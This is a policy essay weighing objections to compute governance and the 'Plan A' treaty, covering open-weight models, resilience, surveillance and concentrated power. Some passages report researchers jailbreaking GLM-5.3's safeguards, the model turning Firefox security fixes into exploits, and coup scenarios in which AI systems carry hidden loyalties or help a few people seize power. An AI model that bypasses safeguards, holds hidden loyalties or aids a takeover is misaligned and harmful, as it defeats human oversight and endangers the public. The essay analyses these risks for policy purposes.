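People who support export controls in order to beat China would also object that Plan A shrinks America's lead in compute. By Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also get access to published American research. The AI Futures Project sees this as part of what would persuade Beijing to sign, but many of the politicians who want chips tracked would see it as losing to China.

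Funding for verification research is much easier to agree on. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes it among measures that should be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own development. Governments can fund this research before deciding whether they want a treaty. If they delay funding until they are sure they want one, they will have to rely on inspectors in every large data centre while engineers develop something less intrusive.

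## The objection from open models and resilience

Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. Compute governance gives governments a lot of control over who trains a powerful model, but very little over who runs it once the developer has published the weights. Defenders of open models think governments should accept this and prepare for a world in which capable AI is everywhere.

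### Why release weakens control over compute

Training the 400-billion-parameter example model would take 16,384 H100 chips about two months, which the developer pays for once. At one byte per parameter, the finished model takes up 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary server with eight of them can hold the model. At 40% of their top speed, those eight chips could produce up to 4,000 tokens a second, enough for eight ordinary answers.

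None of the compute measures described so far would cover that server. Its chips add up to about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the limit in the November rule on remote access. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep twice that many chips outside a monitored site. Cheaper hardware runs weaker models, but they are not useless. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on one server 10 points below the overall leader on a capability index, and puts the best model that runs on a single chip 23 points below the leader.

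A developer that keeps its weights can still withdraw a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It could not have done this if it had published the weights. Users can also strip out a published model's safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that this takes little effort and that thousands of stripped versions are already in circulation.

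The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release and publish a safety framework, but can't later shut down the copies or check who is using them. The developer will hear about an incident only if somebody reports it. A government that wants to limit access to a dangerous capability must therefore restrict the release of weights or accept that the capability will spread.

### How far behind open models are

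How much that matters depends on how good the published models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a capability index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The table combines two of these results with Mozilla's estimate from METR's data and an Epoch AI estimate that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

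| What is compared | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| General capability | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The first two figures are for December 3, 2026. They understate the distance to the true frontier because companies have stronger unreleased models. The figures also grow between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. But there is no sign that open models are falling steadily further behind. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

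According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the leading open models are Chinese, even though the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. This sevenfold advantage in chips has evidently not put American companies years ahead of models that anyone can download. Chinese developers narrow the gap by renting chips abroad and distilling American models, so stricter controls might widen it somewhat.

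### The case that open-model developers make

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in a 2023 essay, "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". Researchers had proposed that governments license the development of frontier models. Howard replied that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be misused, so requiring that guarantee would stop developers from releasing such models. Governments and a few companies would then have the full models, he argued, while everyone else got restricted versions. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses instead.

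California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, made this a political fight in 2024. Its shutdown requirement was a problem for developers of open models, who can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Legislators narrowed it to copies under the developer's control, but many defenders of open models still opposed the bill, partly because developers could have been held responsible for harm done with modified versions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, say the fight brought together groups that had been separately sceptical of catastrophic risk. Some were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars who thought the state was restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs a reasonable person could reject.

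By 2026 much of the industry defended open weights. That July, more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic is not among them. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, for reasons of varying strength that include safety research, competition and the likelihood that innovation would move overseas.

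Advocates of open release argue that it helps safety research because many outsiders will find flaws that a company's own staff miss or keep quiet about. This argument holds up well under different forecasts, since someone who expects dangerous AI soon has even more reason to want outsiders studying it. But it supports giving researchers access more than releasing models to everyone. A government could require companies to let outside researchers experiment on models inside secure data centres, as Plan A does. Open releases also disclose less than the term suggests. Mozilla looked at 16 notable releases and found that none came with enough information about the training data to meet the standard definition of open source.

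The argument about competition is that companies that can download a good model aren't tied to one supplier. Prices give this some support, since Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. But users of open models still depend on the companies that supply compute. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common difficulty with using open models, cited by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure and computing. Several of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud computing, and free models bring them customers.

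Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restriction will fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep up. Restriction could fail in this way and still concentrate power, as critics also warn, if law-abiding companies obeyed the rule while criminals got their models elsewhere. The claim that restriction fails is strongest against a ban by the United States alone. China's government could also stop its companies from publishing weights, and if both countries did so, few developers elsewhere could quickly replace them.

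### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They reject non-proliferation, which for them covers limits on access such as export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open weights. A society that relies on keeping AI in a few hands is vulnerable if someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. And if most applications run on the same few models, one flaw can expose all of them, as happened with the worms that attacked Windows in the 2000s.

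They would put the defences closer to where harm occurs. Someone who gets an AI system's advice on making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures also work against people who never use AI. On cybersecurity, the same critics point out that tools that find software flaws better than people do have been free to download for years. Defenders used them to fix their own systems, with the advantage of inside knowledge.

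Kapoor and Narayanan updated the argument in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. But they think such controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open models are close behind the frontier. A longer delay would require governments to restrict open weights and perhaps even paid access to closed models.

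They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are such a bottleneck for training frontier models, but the claim holds for models already released. Unlike someone with a copied bomb design, who still needs uranium, anyone who copies a model's weights already has the trained model and needs only enough chips to run it.

### What depends on the forecast

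In his slides on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan forecasts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It argues that the boldest users, not cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly, it thinks, without going through their institutions. It also argues that AI companies can use their own models for research immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay an intelligence explosion.

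Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about misuse depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers. It never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise its work. Whether defenders will benefit more is also a forecast, and the answer could be different for software than for biology.

If AI does change the world quickly, defensive measures such as screening DNA orders and fixing hospital computers become more urgent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the slow forecast but suggests that the policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because a country must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. But resilience takes time to build. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all this. With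 open models three to seven months behind the frontier, a defence that takes three years to build will arrive long after the capability it was meant to counter.

The argument for leaving open release alone depends much more on the forecast of how AI will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by whether they help in every future, as whistleblower protection and early-warning systems do. Promoting competition through open models helps if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But this would only stop future releases, since models that are already published stay published. The policy is therefore safe only if the warning comes before someone releases a model that is too dangerous.

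### The evidence from GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with open models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks.

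Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser before most users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by researchers at Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of compute each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer. A $1,000 job is far too small to reach any compute threshold or show up in a cluster register.

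Both sides can cite this case. It shows that a published model can do serious harm and that its developer can't add missing safeguards afterwards. But software companies can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would protect users against attackers using any model. This is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor want. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

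In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its own model with abilities similar to those of GLM-5.3. Selected defenders had several months to use it before GLM-5.3 came out, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that restriction would delay the spread of these abilities by only months, but those months were useful because the defenders had a plan for them.

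### The dispute over Plan A's ban

The ban in Plan A would begin after 2030 and apply only to new models. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, defends the ban in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), though he calls it a real loss of freedom. Companies would stop training models for release, and nobody would search computers for existing models.

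Alexander doubts that there will be many open frontier models left to ban. Recent open models cost over $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give one away. But the cost of reaching any given capability also falls. Alexander says chip prices fall 30% a year. If algorithms also become 2.83 times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, a $10 billion capability will cost $100 million after a little over three years. Companies willing to spend only $100 million could then keep releasing open models, but these would be years behind the frontier instead of months. Distillation might shorten the delay. If companies did stop releasing frontier models on their own, a ban would have little effect, good or bad.

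Plan A's duty to publish algorithms and code would let any company with enough compute build a comparable model. Under the plan's forecast for 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that a criminal needs much less compute to remove a finished model's safeguards than to train a model from published code. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that leaked weights would greatly speed up secret projects.

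Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, says it is misleading to describe the plan as close to mandatory open source when it bans open weights. The authors answer that the main benefit of open-source software is that people can inspect it, and that code and training data are easier to inspect than billions of weights. One reader disagreed and would rather have the weights, because several good techniques for studying a model's internal workings need nothing else. Another pointed out that as training relies more on reinforcement learning, the training code becomes less useful for predicting how the finished model will behave. One of the authors then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which weakens their case.

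Published algorithms also help fewer people than open weights do. A rival company with thousands of chips could use them, but a hospital that now runs a downloaded model on its own server has no means of training one. The hospital could still pay a company to run a model for it, but independence from such companies is a large part of what defenders of open weights want to keep.

Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the ban but leave out the duty to publish algorithms, which would concentrate power without the measure meant to spread it. This danger seems realistic. Governments are already used to controlling technology, so a ban would come easily to them, while AI companies would fight forced publication because it would take away one of their main commercial advantages.

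In reply to a review by a critic known as 1a3orn, an *AI 2040* (2026) co-author wrote that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". That makes sense for models below the plan's capability ceiling, since inspectors would still watch the large data centres where anyone could train something stronger. Secret projects would have better models to start from, but the transparency plan describes leaked weights as not necessarily fatal. Dropping the ban would remove one of the plan's clearest conflicts with open-source developers, though they would still have to accept limits on how capable their models could be.

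### Which instruments open-source advocates can accept

Defenders of open models don't have a single position on compute, but their arguments make some instruments much easier to accept than others.

| Instrument | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure above a compute threshold | Mostly | Developers can do it before release |
| Duty to shut down or monitor every copy | No | Impossible after release |
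| Licences to train or release models | No | Officials could refuse open release |
| Export controls on chips | Divided | Kapoor and Narayanan call them modest; Nvidia opposes them |
| Location checks on exported chips | Possibly | They don't limit who may publish a model |
| Treaty with a capability ceiling | Difficult, even without a ban on open weights | It limits what anyone may release |
| Public funding for compute | Yes | The open letter asks for wider access |

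Supporters of thresholds often answer the open-source objection by saying that thresholds spare small developers. The current laws do spare them. Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the start-up Arcee AI, is below every threshold. But the thresholds may spare large developers too. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. By the 6ND formula, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, twenty times as many as the example model used. Unless Amazon used a great deal of reinforcement learning, Ergo, the best American open model, is probably exempt from the state laws. That makes the laws easy for open-source developers to accept, but of little use against the models that worry critics of open release.

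The Trump administration has so far avoided a ban. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary vetting scheme, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to announce on its website that its customer service runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim is to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. But a disclosure rule for companies would not stop a hacker from using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

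## The objection from concentrated power

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own server doesn't need anyone's permission. If they have to use a licensed data centre instead, somebody else can read their requests, refuse them, or switch off the chips. Critics of compute governance fear that whoever holds these powers will use them for purposes other than safety.

### How control of compute becomes power over people

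A government that can see how people use compute can learn what they are planning. If it also licenses compute, its officials can decide who may start an AI business or do research. An off-switch would let the government punish someone before a court heard the case.

How much this matters depends on how heavily institutions rely on AI. A newspaper that lost its AI service today would work more slowly for a while. If AI did most of its research and accounts, the newspaper might not be able to publish at all, and a hospital or an opposition party could be just as dependent. A control that legislators approved when AI was merely useful could give its holder far more power ten years later, without any change in the law.

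Compute is already more concentrated than income. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. The American share of AI compute is 72%. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, income could become as concentrated as compute.

Critics disagree about whom to fear. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses to the plan, Séb Krier, who works on policy for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, says he thinks people's reactions depend on whether they worry most about AI taking over, companies taking over, or governments abusing their power. People in countries with little compute also worry that a foreign state will decide what they may use. A licensing office could ease one of these fears and worsen another, because it might restrain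 a powerful company while giving a president a tool to use against opponents.

### Government access to private conversations

In a July 2026 review, *AI 2040*, the critic 1a3orn objects to Plan A's optical taps, inspection equipment that would let governments read data-centre traffic. Plan A forecasts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI, so this traffic would include business plans, medical questions and political strategy. The objection is weaker against the hash-based checks described earlier, in which the operator keeps the data.

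Plan A would protect some conversations through "zero data retention", under which an AI company does not store what users ask or what the model answers. The table shows 1a3orn's figures for the plan's worldwide caps on compute at each level of privacy.

| Protection | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the combined caps |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
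| Partial ("probabilistic") zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The smallest cap would allow more private use than one might expect from its percentage. 100,000 H100s running the 400-billion-parameter example model at 40% of their top speed could generate about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or roughly one 500-token answer for every person on Earth. A model with 13 billion active parameters could give everyone about thirty such answers a day. That is enough for ordinary conversations with a modest chatbot but far too little for businesses that run on AI agents.

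Privacy would also shrink as the stock of chips grew. The first two caps would cover half of the 200 million H100-equivalents that the plan assumes for the start of 2029. Once the stock reached 100 billion, the same caps would cover about a thousandth of it.

1a3orn also complains that nothing would enforce the privacy rules. The United States could destroy Chinese data centres if China secretly trained a forbidden model, but the plan contains no comparable penalty for either government reading its own citizens' conversations. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan.

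Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse in an unregulated race. Another commenter noted that the US government can in theory already obtain conversations with models on American servers. Under Plan A more countries would have good AI companies, and because these couldn't compete much on capability, they might compete on privacy. 1a3orn doubted that governments would care enough about privacy for this to happen, and would rather rely on start-ups.

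Another reader pointed out that with direct access to the hardware, the government would no longer have to ask a company for its records and give a reason. Although the government could lie about its reason, the change is serious because a company that receives an improper request can refuse it, challenge it in court or tell the press.

Scott Alexander says in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people already live with this sort of monitoring. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about the killer's ChatGPT conversations, and the company decided not to. Zero data retention would give users more privacy than that. But in this case a company read the conversations and decided for itself whether to involve the police, which is a smaller power than a government reading them directly.

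### Who decides when to use the switch

1a3orn also objects that Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China could halt each other's chips but has almost no procedure for settling disputes before either does.

In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents threaten each other and bargain until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. 1a3orn contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what could trigger a shutdown.

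Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thought that even a loosely governed deal would be better than none. 1a3orn replied that the looseness would make the deal harder to sign, because either country could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by provoking a shutdown of both. Also, in nuclear deterrence, radar can show that missiles are coming, whereas the evidence for an AI emergency might be the opinion of experts who disagree.

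Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. They would be valuable hostages, and a government that expected to lose them might act first, perhaps after a false alarm. Friedman also disputes the claim that the system would need no trust, because both governments would have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes.

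Citizens would be in a weaker position than either government, since they have no switch of their own. A commenter on the review argued more generally that the governments and companies carrying out any plan to spread power could drop the parts that spread it, such as Plan A's privacy rules, and would always gain by doing so. Kokotajlo answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much better than one global dictator.

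The commenter assumes that the people in charge want as much power as possible and can cooperate to get it. Elections, courts, and rivalry between the US and Chinese governments make that harder. But the rivalry would do little to protect privacy, because neither government loses much when the other spies on its own people.

### Krier's case against state power

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes and answers nine objections from Krier. One is that too much power in companies is bad, but past horrors more often depended on the machinery of the state. Network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would add to that machinery. Krier says the plan's designers built its checks to catch a country breaking the deal and gave little thought to a government abusing its own powers. Krier would prefer overlapping and competing institutions, with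 precautions for narrow dangers such as engineered diseases.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US government already has most of these powers. It can inspect data centres, take control of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, and block a model's release with export controls. The group argues that the taps would spread power, because foreign governments and the public could see what American officials can see now. It also denies wanting a central planner. Under its proposal, regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, the evidence would be public, and companies could trade permits under some of the limits.

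One reader objected that a switch inside a chip could work before a judge became involved, whereas the government's existing powers use up political capital and might fail in court. One author also conceded that Plan A would make governments more involved in AI than they are now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to use their powers badly.

Publishing how companies train their models would give outsiders a better chance of noticing if a company or government had trained a model to serve it secretly. But training records don't show who is reading a particular customer's conversations, so the AI Futures Project's reply is much stronger on hidden control of AI than on surveillance.

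The reply also fits the United States better than China. Friedman criticises the plan for saying that AI would not concentrate power in China by default. That may be true of the global frontier, but the Communist Party could still use AI to tighten its control at home. Friedman also thinks the Chinese state is poorly suited to independent audits and to outside limits on the Party's discretion.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

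Alexander thinks critics treat ordinary regulation as if it were dictatorship. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The United States regulates medicines such as Xanax in a similar way. Factories and pharmacies register and are inspected, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can check. Alexander, who deals with these rules as a doctor, says they cause endless irritation and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people never notice the system.

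Alexander guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, up from around the middle. Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. If their production were on track to roughly double, governments might limit it through tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI.

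Alexander adds that the January 2026 rule on selling chips to China introduced several checks with little protest. Chipmakers had to have the chips tested, verify their customers' identities, make sure those customers did the same for their own customers, and certify the physical security of sites.

The comparison works well for registration and inspection, because knowing who owns a chip factory is no more oppressive than knowing who owns a Xanax factory. The January checks are weaker evidence, since they applied only to sales to China and did not let officials read traffic or stop a chip.

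Medicine has no equivalent of the off-switch. A drug regulator can close a factory, but it can't disable the pills people already have, and no foreign government shares its power to close the factory. A halt to AI chips could also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at once, while a shortage of one drug harms the people who need that drug.

Uranium can generate electricity, which, like computing, has countless uses. A government can keep uranium out of bombs without monitoring how people use electricity, because the dangerous steps happen before the electricity reaches the grid. AI chips do dangerous and harmless work side by side, so finding the dangerous work is much harder without looking at how people use the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to stop only the dangerous uses while keeping nearly all the others private. The secure computers described earlier might come close for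 some treaty rules, but engineers haven't finished them.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Supporters of strict controls often describe the choice as one between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay in the benefits of AI. Some opponents reply that this leaves out the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, which strict controls could increase, especially where democracy is already weakening. Such a future might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. People who hold this view can still support mild measures such as some export controls and identity checks on customers.

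The trade-off can be written as

net change in expected harm = change in chance of AI catastrophe + w × change in chance of lasting tyranny

where w is how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with an AI catastrophe. Suppose controls cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 12%. If the two are equally bad, w is 1 and the controls are worthwhile, since −10 + 7 = −3. If tyranny is half as bad again, w is 1.5 and the controls do slightly more harm than good, since −10 + 10.5 = 0.5.

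The AI Futures Project disputes that controls make tyranny more likely. It thinks an unregulated race would probably end with one company, or that company and its government, holding most of the power. If the chance of tyranny were 20% under a race and 12% under a deal, the deal would reduce both risks, so nobody would need to settle the value of w. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among Plan A's aims.

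Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a race could lead to tyranny. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that replaced these people could be loyal to one leader. The head of an AI company could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would pass on to the ones they helped build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design weapons.

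Compute affects how large such a workforce could be. By one estimate, the biggest AI company could have about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, that would be enough to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

This supports the AI Futures Project's claim about races, but it also supports Krier's fear of governments. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state, military officials and company leaders among the likely plotters. They advise governments to avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary. With only one project, they argue, no rival could check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. They accept that centralisation might slow a race and make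 models harder to steal.

Alexander says critics who reject Plan A should explain to the public how they would prevent companies from taking over. Krier wants societies to learn by trial and error. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. He favours independent audits and more transparency. Friedman proposes starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country can reverse, with outside bodies to settle disputes.

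None of these proposals would prevent concentration if one company quickly built AI far better than everyone else's. An audit could reveal the company's lead but not remove it, and Friedman's gradual steps might take too long. But if AI improves slowly, rivals and legislators will have time to respond, and critics don't need a special plan to stop one company from taking over. Alexander's demand for an alternative is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already expect a fast race. Naam says evidence that AI could rapidly take off and escape control would change his mind.

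Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is unsure whether superhuman AI is close, and his essay *d/acc* (2025) calls for faster work on defensive technology. He proposes that the two camps in the disagreement over forecasts agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. If enough of them appeared, people who now oppose a slowdown would become much more open to one. Both sides could accept this because each expects events to prove it right.

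Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have rushed past earlier red lines almost without noticing. Another problem is that meters and off-switches in chips could take years to develop and install, so work would have to begin before the warning signs appeared. Critics who fear the equipment itself would then have to accept it while their own forecast still looked right.

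### Large companies and countries with little compute

Rules that restrain AI companies could also protect the largest of them from competition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that established companies might capture a central authority over compute, and that the authority could suppress academic and open-source research. Microsoft, for instance, could meet Plan A's security requirements for data centres more easily than a university could. The reporting laws now in force carry less of this risk, because they place most duties on big companies. Big AI companies also might not welcome Plan A, because its authors expect it to reduce the companies' profits sharply.

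Many people who worry about corporate power don't start from forecasts of superhuman AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, sees AI today as a means of concentrating power in a few large companies. It notes that some challengers depend on those companies, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that fears of extinction have helped the industry by making its products seem supremely powerful. The group's proposed remedies include worker organising and a "zero-trust" policy agenda, neither of which depends on how soon AI surpasses people.

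Scholars of the commons (resources that communities share and govern together) object to how compute is distributed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes a "compute divide" between a few organisations able to train frontier models and everyone else. Those few organisations also decide which systems to build and how to evaluate them. A limit on new chips could preserve this divide, because those who already had chips would keep them.

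AI compute is divided just as unequally between countries. Countries other than the United States and China have nearly four-fifths of the world's people but have received about 18% of the AI compute delivered since 2022. The hardware paper discusses a "Compute South", where data centres mostly run models rather than train the best ones, and a "Compute Desert", which has almost no AI computing. Compute South countries have less influence over how companies develop AI, and Compute Desert countries have few ways to use compute governance. Some governments already see compute governance proposals as protectionism.

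A switch shared by Washington and Beijing would add to this inequality. A French or Brazilian company whose chips had the switch could lose the use of them in a dispute that didn't involve its government. Plan A offers smaller powers a share of compute for joining, which might persuade some of them. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia, where the rivals would put their vulnerable data centres, as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

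### Compute measures that spread power

Fear of concentrated power can also be a reason to regulate compute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wants off-switches in advanced AI systems and wants antitrust officials to stop a few companies from dominating the industry. A regulator can't limit a company's share of the world's chips without knowing how many chips the company has. The table compares ways of using the same tools.

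| Tool | Version that concentrates power | Version that spreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Officials keep a secret list of users | The public can see the largest users |
| Limit | Licences keep out new companies | A cap limits the leader's share |
| Verification | Officials read all the traffic | Owners prove an agreed fact |
| Off-switch | One authority can stop chosen users | Several authorities must agree, and it stops everyone |
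| Public compute | One national project uses it | Many independent groups use it |

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute. For sensitive work, developers would give the details to trusted outsiders, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, and publish a redacted version. A public register of large users would serve the same purpose, and it need not include ordinary customers. The cluster reports under President Biden's order went to the Commerce Department, which helps against a reckless company but not if the administration is the danger. A public register would help in both cases because legislators, journalists and rivals could read it.

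Caps on the leader's share are harder to design. Plan A forecasts ten competitive companies, but if the other nine each had a quarter as much compute as the leader, the leader would still hold 31% of the group's total. A 20% cap would force it to give up chips or wait for the others to grow. Someone would also have to decide whether two companies with the same investors counted as one. Davidson and colleagues suggest less direct measures, such as supporting frontier developers and chip supply chains in several countries and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips.

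Shared compute could help universities and smaller countries, as long as the government that paid for it didn't choose every project. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* also describes a way to pool learning instead of hardware, so that groups can contribute to a model without putting their chips in one place. But wider access would also enable more people to train dangerous models. Public compute therefore appeals more to those who fear monopoly than to those who fear misuse, unless the operators check large training runs.

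For verification, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours chips that let owners prove particular facts over chips that let governments restrict their use. The owner would always know what a check was meant to establish and could refuse an illegal demand. That protection depends on the law, since a government could make refusal a crime. The paper therefore suggests that countries write limits on the system into their laws or even their constitutions.

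Off-switches are the hardest choice. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin argues that some pause buttons concentrate power far more than others. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction would let a few actors cause a worldwide loss of compute. Buterin considers this much better than letting them cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves, because whoever presses the button also loses compute. An all-or-nothing switch would be useless for silencing one newspaper, but nearly as useless for stopping one dangerous project, since it would also shut down every hospital that relied on the same kind of chips.
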